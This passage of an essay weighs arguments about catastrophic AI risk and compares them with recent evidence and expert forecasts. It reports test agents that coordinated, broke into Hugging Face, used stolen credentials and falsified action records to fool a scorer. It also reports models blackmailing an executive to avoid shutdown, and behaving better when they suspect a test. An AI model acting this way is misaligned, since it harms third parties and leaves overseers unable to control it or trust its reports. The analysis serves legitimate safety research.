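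But diminishing returns do not necessarily slow progress, because the amount of research can also grow. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the last, but also lets developers run four times as much AI research. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is the best answer, since extra researchers help little if they are all waiting for chips. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is getting much better at each narrow task involved in building a model, but predicts that growing complexity will limit the overall pace.

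*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical assessment of such criticisms, considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt a thousandfold leap, but a much smaller one might be dangerous.

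Thorstad recognises that Carlsmith's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, but he thinks the argument is harder to complete without one. Slower progress would give governments and rival AI projects time to react. Its defenders would also have to show how fairly ordinary abilities, such as hacking and raising money, could together end humanity. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it, since safety methods designed for today's systems might not work on theirs.

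### Whether AI would turn against people

Yann LeCun rejects the premise that highly capable AI would seek power. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports the argument he made while he was Meta's AI chief. He argued that the smartest person in a company is not automatically the boss, because the drive to dominate is separate from intelligence and stronger in some people than in others. In his view, a machine would not acquire this drive just by becoming more intelligent; somebody would have to build it in, and designers can build in obedience instead.

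LeCun expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a summary of a talk he gave at MIT. He still considers the danger overstated. He proposes "objective-driven" AI, which would predict the results of its possible actions and choose those that best met its objective, within guardrails set by its designers. Digital Watch reports that he considers such systems safe by construction and compares the task to making aircraft safe.

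LeCun is right that intelligence does not bring a lust for power, but instrumental convergence does not depend on one, as Omohundro's chess robot illustrates. His case therefore depends on the guardrails. Their designers would have to define harm well enough to cover situations they had never imagined, which is much like the original problem of giving a machine the right goals. Even if his design worked, it would not make systems built in other ways safe. Carlsmith's doubts about learning from crashes also apply to the comparison with aircraft.

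In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions instrumental convergence. He distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Bostrom's predictions about what a superintelligence will do depend on the second claim, which does not follow from the first.

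Gallow tests the second claim with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For example, every set of desires that favours taking over a power station has a mirror-image set that favours leaving it alone.

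Gallow does find some biases, mostly when Sia faces a series of choices:

- She tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between A and B, but could first change her desires so that she would pick A. If she already prefers A, the change gains her nothing, and if she prefers B, it costs her something.
- She tends to keep her options open. If she can take one prize now or wait for any of four others, and her desires for the five are equally uncertain, the chance that the first is her favourite is only one in five.
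- She slightly favours acts whose results are more predictable.

However, a bias towards keeping options open can favour risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. The bias favours roulette because it can lead to more choices. A bias towards a choice also need not make that choice likely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but does not make catastrophe the default outcome.

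One weakness of Gallow's argument is that Sia can care about every detail of history, including her own actions, so she may dislike gathering resources as much as she likes what they would let her do. An agent that cares only about this year's sales has no such dislike. Gallow replies that real agents act in a world with all its details, and that we shouldn't assume an agent has no preferences about them.

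A more serious problem is that developers do not choose an AI system's desires at random. They train systems to complete long tasks, which might make seeking resources more common than in Gallow's model, or might give the systems the harmless goals their developers intended. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and he calls for empirical work on what AI systems will actually want. His result is a good reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from the variety of possible goals, but it applies much less to trained systems. In a discussion of his draft, Gallow added that plans for gaining power are more numerous but also less predictable than others, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

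Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, does not belong there.

### Whether society would contain it

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under its control. They argue that AI systems can become more capable without gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

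Their argument begins with the delay between an invention and its effects. Companies have to turn a new AI method into products, and then people have to reorganise their work around those products. Electric generators had little visible effect on American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories. The need for safety adds to the delay. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when hospitals used it. Companies took more than two decades to develop self-driving cars, because mistakes on real roads are too dangerous for rapid trial and error.

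The next step in the argument is that power matters more than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them change the climate, which their ancestors could not do. AI is another tool, so we should compare it with people who are using AI rather than people working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting lead over the best human forecasters would refute the first prediction, but a tie would not.

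Sceptics also argue that organisations do not hand important decisions to untested systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Operators can also restrict a system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs.

A system that behaved well only during tests would defeat this process. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that testers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception, and that further defences would remain if testers missed it. This is plausible for systems not much more capable than their testers, but the two sides disagree about whether it holds for a superintelligence.

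AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that control can work without alignment. The first claim has a gap, because hospitals may take decades to adopt a system, but its developer can use it for research immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan limit the claim in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they write that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same seems true of a misaligned agent that has escaped its operators. Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, although armies have powerful weapons and rivals to keep up with.

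Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. "Speculative" describes the kind of uncertainty, not the size of the risk. Further observations settled the question about the asteroid, but nobody knows whether researchers will settle the one about AI before someone builds a dangerous system.

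The disagreement matters because the remedies conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour helping society withstand and recover from harm (resilience) over keeping powerful AI in few hands (nonproliferation). Resilience includes checking orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software. Making powerful AI widely available to defenders would help too, but if a superintelligence could escape control, wide access would also give more people the chance to release one. Restricting AI to a few developers would reduce that danger but concentrate power.

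Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2026 essay that nonproliferation would gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had accepted their account of AI's slow economic effects but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary controls. They concede that the American government has been bad at investing in resilience, which weakens a defence that depends on competent government.

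Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more open to the possibility of sudden change. In 2025 they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and thought AI research would probably be automated gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

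In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study self-improvement, among other things. They still expect human institutions to set the pace of change, but say adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". In 2025, by contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that keeping control would not require drastic policies. They remain on the sceptical side, but their case for containment now depends more openly on Thorstad being right about speed.

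### Whether talk of extinction serves companies or distracts from present harms

Other critics object to the debate itself. Some say that talk of extinction serves AI companies by making their products seem immensely powerful, which attracts investors and flatters the people in charge. O'Shaughnessy (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, noted that OpenAI advertised future systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that the idea of existential risk, inflated by a speculative investment bubble, functions mainly as an ideological distraction from corporate surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

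The worry that talk of extinction risk distracts from other problems is plausible, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that it lacks empirical support. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) observes that a real possibility of human extinction makes every other problem look small. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September, and counts at least one such episode a year since 2023. But a surge of attention to safety does not show that other problems received less.

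Evidence could show whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. Researchers could check whether newspapers print fewer stories about biased or intrusive AI when extinction is in the news, or whether legislators drop bills on those subjects. Lobbying records might show that companies that warn of extinction in public oppose rules about present harms in private. The best evidence so far concerns charity. David Thorstad writes that belief in an intelligence explosion helped move donations away from global health and development and towards preventing existential catastrophe. In the Into AI Safety interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he argues for concentrating on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

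Companies' self-interest is a good reason to discount what they say about their own products, whether they promise benefits or warn of disaster, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. It also does not explain every warning. MIRI wants companies to stop building superintelligence altogether, and Sinha mentions an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned while warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

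Whether extinction risk is a distraction also depends on how large it is. If the chance of extinction is close to zero, money spent on preventing it could have saved people from malaria. If the chance is 5%, the spending may be too small. Some measures would be worthwhile either way. Narayanan and Kapoor think inequality and surveillance matter more than extinction if AI is a normal technology, but they support making AI companies more transparent whichever side is right.

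## What recent AI systems can do and how they have behaved

When Carlsmith published his argument in 2021, nobody could test its claims about AI systems that plan, gain power and act in ways their developers did not intend. Researchers can now compare some of those claims with how the systems of 2026 perform and behave. None of these systems is a superintelligence, so the comparison tests the early steps of the argument better than the later ones.

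### What the systems can do

The United Nations panel's July 2026 report describes rapid progress on standard tests. The best models correctly answered 36% of the doctoral-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond test in 2023, and about 95% by 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel warns that a model may have memorised published answers during training, which would inflate its score. It also finds that AI systems are still unreliable, often get facts wrong and struggle with long projects.

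An AI system's ability to complete long projects matters more to the argument about danger than its ability to answer exam questions, because taking power would require many steps. The panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Length here means the time a human expert would need for the task, and the usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. If agents could manage one-hour tasks today and the trend continued, they would reach 40-hour tasks in about 21 months at the faster pace and 37 at the slower. The finding covers only software work, and AI may be improving more slowly at running a company or winning an election.

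Hacking would help an AI system gain power, and AI has improved at it very quickly. On CyberGym, a test in which agents must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel also reports that one model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, and developers have so far limited access to the strongest of these models.

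Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had predicted. The panel also reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the test's hardest level and helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

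According to the UN panel, AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and agents have beaten human researchers at AI engineering tasks of up to two hours. The agents' success rates fell on eight-hour tasks, though newer models probably do better. A computer can check the answers to many mathematical problems, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a research question is worth asking. If humans still have to choose what to work on, that could be the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes in the dispute about self-improvement.

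However, Carlsmith's argument requires AI to be good only at planning and at some tasks that bring power, not at everything. The results in mathematics and hacking make that premise much easier to believe than it was in 2021. But AI systems still struggle with complex projects, which is a reason to doubt that they could already run a long campaign against organised opposition.

### The Hugging Face incident

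In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was under contract to METR from the research group Redwood Research.

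OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. But the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them started a message board on an internal system the agents shared. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, and the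 rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of them. Agents set up mailboxes and a system of vetoes, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The coordination did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

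On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day, it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of other agents abandoned what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents eventually took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

The attack weakened sharply early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that the investigators identified as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know why the agents stopped, so it is unclear how much anyone's defences helped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. According to OpenAI, agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems over the following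 six days.

The known damage to Hugging Face was limited. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform. The company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that defenders can use AI too.

### Why the agents attacked

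The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to pass their test. Their motives have to be inferred from their chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face.

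An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents. They were mistaken about it, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. They could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they had already generated.

The incident resembles Omohundro's story of a chess robot that breaks into other machines. Passing a test is a harmless goal, but 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure. None of this required a drive to dominate, which LeCun says designers would have to build in.

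Unlike the chess robot, which protects itself, some of the agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. One agent told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". The agents were mostly copies of one model, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why so many helped each other. Their willingness to sacrifice themselves is little reassurance to people who worry about AI, because a group of agents that do this for one another might be harder to stop than a single agent that protects itself.

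In their chains of thought, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was not part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server". Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had stolen. Such hesitation seldom changed what the agents did, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack.

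Some agents also falsified the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, investigators found that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples they found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The same technique could hide an agent's actions from a human supervisor who relied on those records.

Both companies have confirmed the break-in, but the evidence about the agents' motives is weaker. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and it may have misled the investigators, who cannot rule this out. They checked a small number of excerpts by hand but had no time to check the classification of the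 100 agents in detail.

### Poor security or faulty training

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about the incident in September. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), three conditions for loss of control were all present: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These closely match the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but here they occurred together in a real system.

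The panel offers two readings of the incident. The default one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several earlier signs that agents were escaping their test environments. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On July 4 their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some tests and wiped the system they had used to communicate. It allowed experiments to resume on July 7, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

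If poor security fully explains the attack, the remedy is fairly conventional. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, and it plans to tighten network restrictions and monitor agents' chains of thought more closely. This explanation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI by restricting and monitoring it, but it also shows that a leading company may fail to take those precautions.

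The panel's more worrying interpretation is that current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and can produce agents that break safety rules they understand and hide what they do. Training rewards agents for high scores, and these agents pursued a high score by means their instructions prohibited. Better security would still help, but more capable agents might find ways around it. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that this was not the only observation of misaligned goals.

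Both readings could be true, since poor security can explain how the agents got out and training can explain why they tried. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet established what in the agents' training was responsible. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned changes would remove the cause. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover those questions, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

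The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no estimate of how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel does not find this uncertainty reassuring, because stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. That seems right, but the incident also gives no direct evidence that AI systems would try to take permanent control of anything, since these agents were, as far as anyone can tell, trying to pass a test.

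### Other cases and controlled experiments

The Hugging Face attack was unusually large, but OpenAI's agents have misbehaved on other occasions. On June 26, about two weeks before the attack, one agent gained full administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. Axios reports that the company's agents also got into other third-party computing environments. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of unauthorised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

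These cases make it hard to dismiss the July attack as a fluke, but they do not show how often agents misbehave. Companies decide which cases to publish and may not detect all of them. The rate also depends on the total number of runs, and would be far higher if a handful of cases came from a thousand runs than from a billion.

Controlled experiments can measure how often a model misbehaves in a given situation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers by giving them access to the email of a fictional company. In one experiment, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail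 less common but did not eliminate it.

The researchers had contrived the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and a model trained on fiction might treat such a convenient secret as a cue to use it. They therefore also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that the model was not simply playing along with an obvious test. It also suggests that tests may understate how often models misbehave, at least when the models can tell that they are being tested. The United Nations panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognizing tests.

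A more recent experiment gives some evidence that developers can reduce misbehaviour. OpenAI gave several leading models computer tasks that it had selected as likely to provoke misbehaviour. All the models used the same general-purpose software, without the extra protections in OpenAI's products. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other model tested. If this result holds in ordinary use, greater capability and better behaviour can go together. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a model that recognises such tasks as tests may behave better in them than it does elsewhere.

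### What would move each side

The evidence supports the claim that training can produce agents that break their instructions, seek access they were not given and sometimes hide what they have done. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps in Carlsmith's argument. The July agents did not defeat determined defenders, and they wasted much of their effort on a check that did not exist. More capable agents might make fewer such mistakes, but they might also be trained more carefully and face better defences.

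People who think the danger is overstated should become more worried if agents escaped from a well-secured system while its operators were watching for trouble. They should worry even more if an agent kept pursuing a goal after finishing its assigned task, for example by secretly copying itself to outside computers when no test remained for it to pass. If misbehaviour increased from one generation of models to the next despite serious efforts to reduce it, that would count against the idea that misbehaviour is an ordinary engineering problem.

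People who expect catastrophe would have reason to worry less if researchers traced the July behaviour to particular features of training, and it disappeared when they changed those features. The change would have to keep working in several generations of more capable models, and in situations that the models treated as real. Methods for examining a model's internal workings could help if they reliably showed whether it was being deceptive, but they are still immature.

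AI systems' performance on long research projects could provide evidence about how fast AI will progress. If they began to complete such projects reliably, including choosing which ideas to pursue, Thorstad's bottleneck would seem less likely to slow progress. If they kept choosing ideas poorly while their scores on other tests approached 100%, there would be more reason to expect slow progress, and more time to find out whether safer training works.

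## How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

People often ask the researchers who know AI best how dangerous a superintelligence would be, because neither the arguments nor the behaviour of today's systems can settle the question. Many of them take the danger seriously, but researchers' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty.

### The Statement on AI Risk

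In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known joint warning, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear disarmament.

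The statement is short enough that people with very different views could sign it. It gives no probability, date or explanation of how AI might cause extinction. It calls for a "global" priority but doesn't name anyone who should act on it, and it proposes no measures, so the head of an AI company could sign it and continue developing AI. Two signatories later gave very different estimates of the risk. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put it at 12%, and the physicist Max Tegmark put it at over 90%.

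### The survey of 2,778 authors

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts sent a survey to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 2,778 replies. One question asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, meaning that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more.

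A second question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one of three versions, chosen at random:

- Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, 1,321 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.
- Asked how likely AI advances were to cause it within the next 100 years, 655 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.
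- Asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it, 661 people gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The survey also covered some of the premises behind the danger. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. Respondents also considered 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. They rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median below even odds. The agents that went looking for credentials and shared infrastructure in July 2026 arguably showed a limited form of that trait.

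### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI researchers know about AI but have no special skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore recruited 80 experts, about 30 of them on AI, and 89 "superforecasters" for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events up to a year or so ahead. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

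Rose Hadshar and the institute later summarised the results on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000. Some news reports omit the lower figure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for example, mentions only that the tournament put the risk near 3%.

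Forecasters who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that it would be very hard to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching them. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once. They also disagreed about whether very advanced AI would arrive at all. When the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

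The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could, without contradiction, think extinction very unlikely and still think too few people were working to prevent it.

More debate does not necessarily lead people to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a structured discussion among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

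### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Those surveys are now old. The closest recent equivalent is the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the panel's ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. One question was about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Forecasters had answered a very similar question in the 2022 tournament, so the medians can be compared.

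| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" means that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even assuming rapid progress, the experts of 2026 were no more worried about the period to 2100 than the experts of 2022. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that four years of fast progress persuaded experts in general that catastrophe is likely. It also doesn't show that anyone became calmer, because the two panels contained different people.

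The 2026 panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. So superforecasters expect serious accidents, but the 2022 results suggest they doubt such accidents would grow into something that kills nearly everyone.

In a second recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts thought that if governments and companies carry on as they are, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm by 2030. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, whether the harm came from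 misuse, misalignment or accident.

"Catastrophic" in that study covers anything from over $100 billion in losses to over a million deaths or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A purely financial loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's would therefore count. So would a permanent dictatorship, which could be an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that experts may have had different ones in mind. The figures are a reason to take AI risks seriously this decade, but nobody can calculate the likelihood of extinction from them.

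### What individual researchers have estimated

Some stark recent warnings include no probability. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. One listener might take "high" to mean 10% and another 60%. At the same event, Hinton warned that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it. In June 2024 he had put the existential threat from AI at over 50% on his own judgement, and at 10–20% after taking other people's views into account.

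In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at the British government's AI safety institute, gave a figure of 50%, assuming someone builds a superintelligence. Someone who doubts that this will happen soon could accept Irving's estimate and still think the overall risk is small.

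At the other end, LeCun put the risk below 0.01% in April 2024, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping people out. That is at most a thousandth of Hubinger's figure, though LeCun's is usually quoted without a time frame. The software engineer Grady Booch put the risk at about zero in December 2023, comparing it to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. James Fodor, whose estimate Hadshar lists, gave 0.0005% by 2120, or one in 200,000.

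Most of these numbers are rough judgements rather than the results of detailed models. In 2023, Bengio explained his estimate of about 20%. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level abilities within ten years and, if it did, a somewhat greater than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would turn those abilities against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives at least 25%, so his 20% is only approximate. Carlsmith's calculation has more steps, but each one is still a judgement.

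### Why the numbers are hard to compare

People often call such figures "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but doom can mean several things. In 2023, Christiano gave about a 20% chance of an AI takeover, but nearly a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. A takeover also might not cause extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has guessed that if AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance of literal human extinction. On that guess, someone who puts takeover at 40% should put extinction by that route at 10%.

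The AI Impacts survey has the same ambiguity because its question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that literal extinction may make up only a small share of the answers, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

Wording can change the answers even when the event stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI advances were to cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Others were asked about loss of control of AI, which is only one way this could happen and so cannot be more likely, but their median was 10%. Respondents to the same survey put the date by which AI would probably outperform people at every task at 2047, but the date by which it could do every occupation at 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

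In another experiment, the way the question was asked had a far larger effect on members of the public. College graduates who were asked for a percentage gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts doubts that percentages confused its own respondents in this way, since a researcher who meant one in a million would presumably round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good defense of the median as a measure of what respondents believed, but it doesn't show that 5% is accurate.

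Self-selection is another possible source of error, but it probably doesn't explain the result. People who worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about it, and only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a charitable movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. However, the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The strongest evidence against self-selection is that the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman AI.

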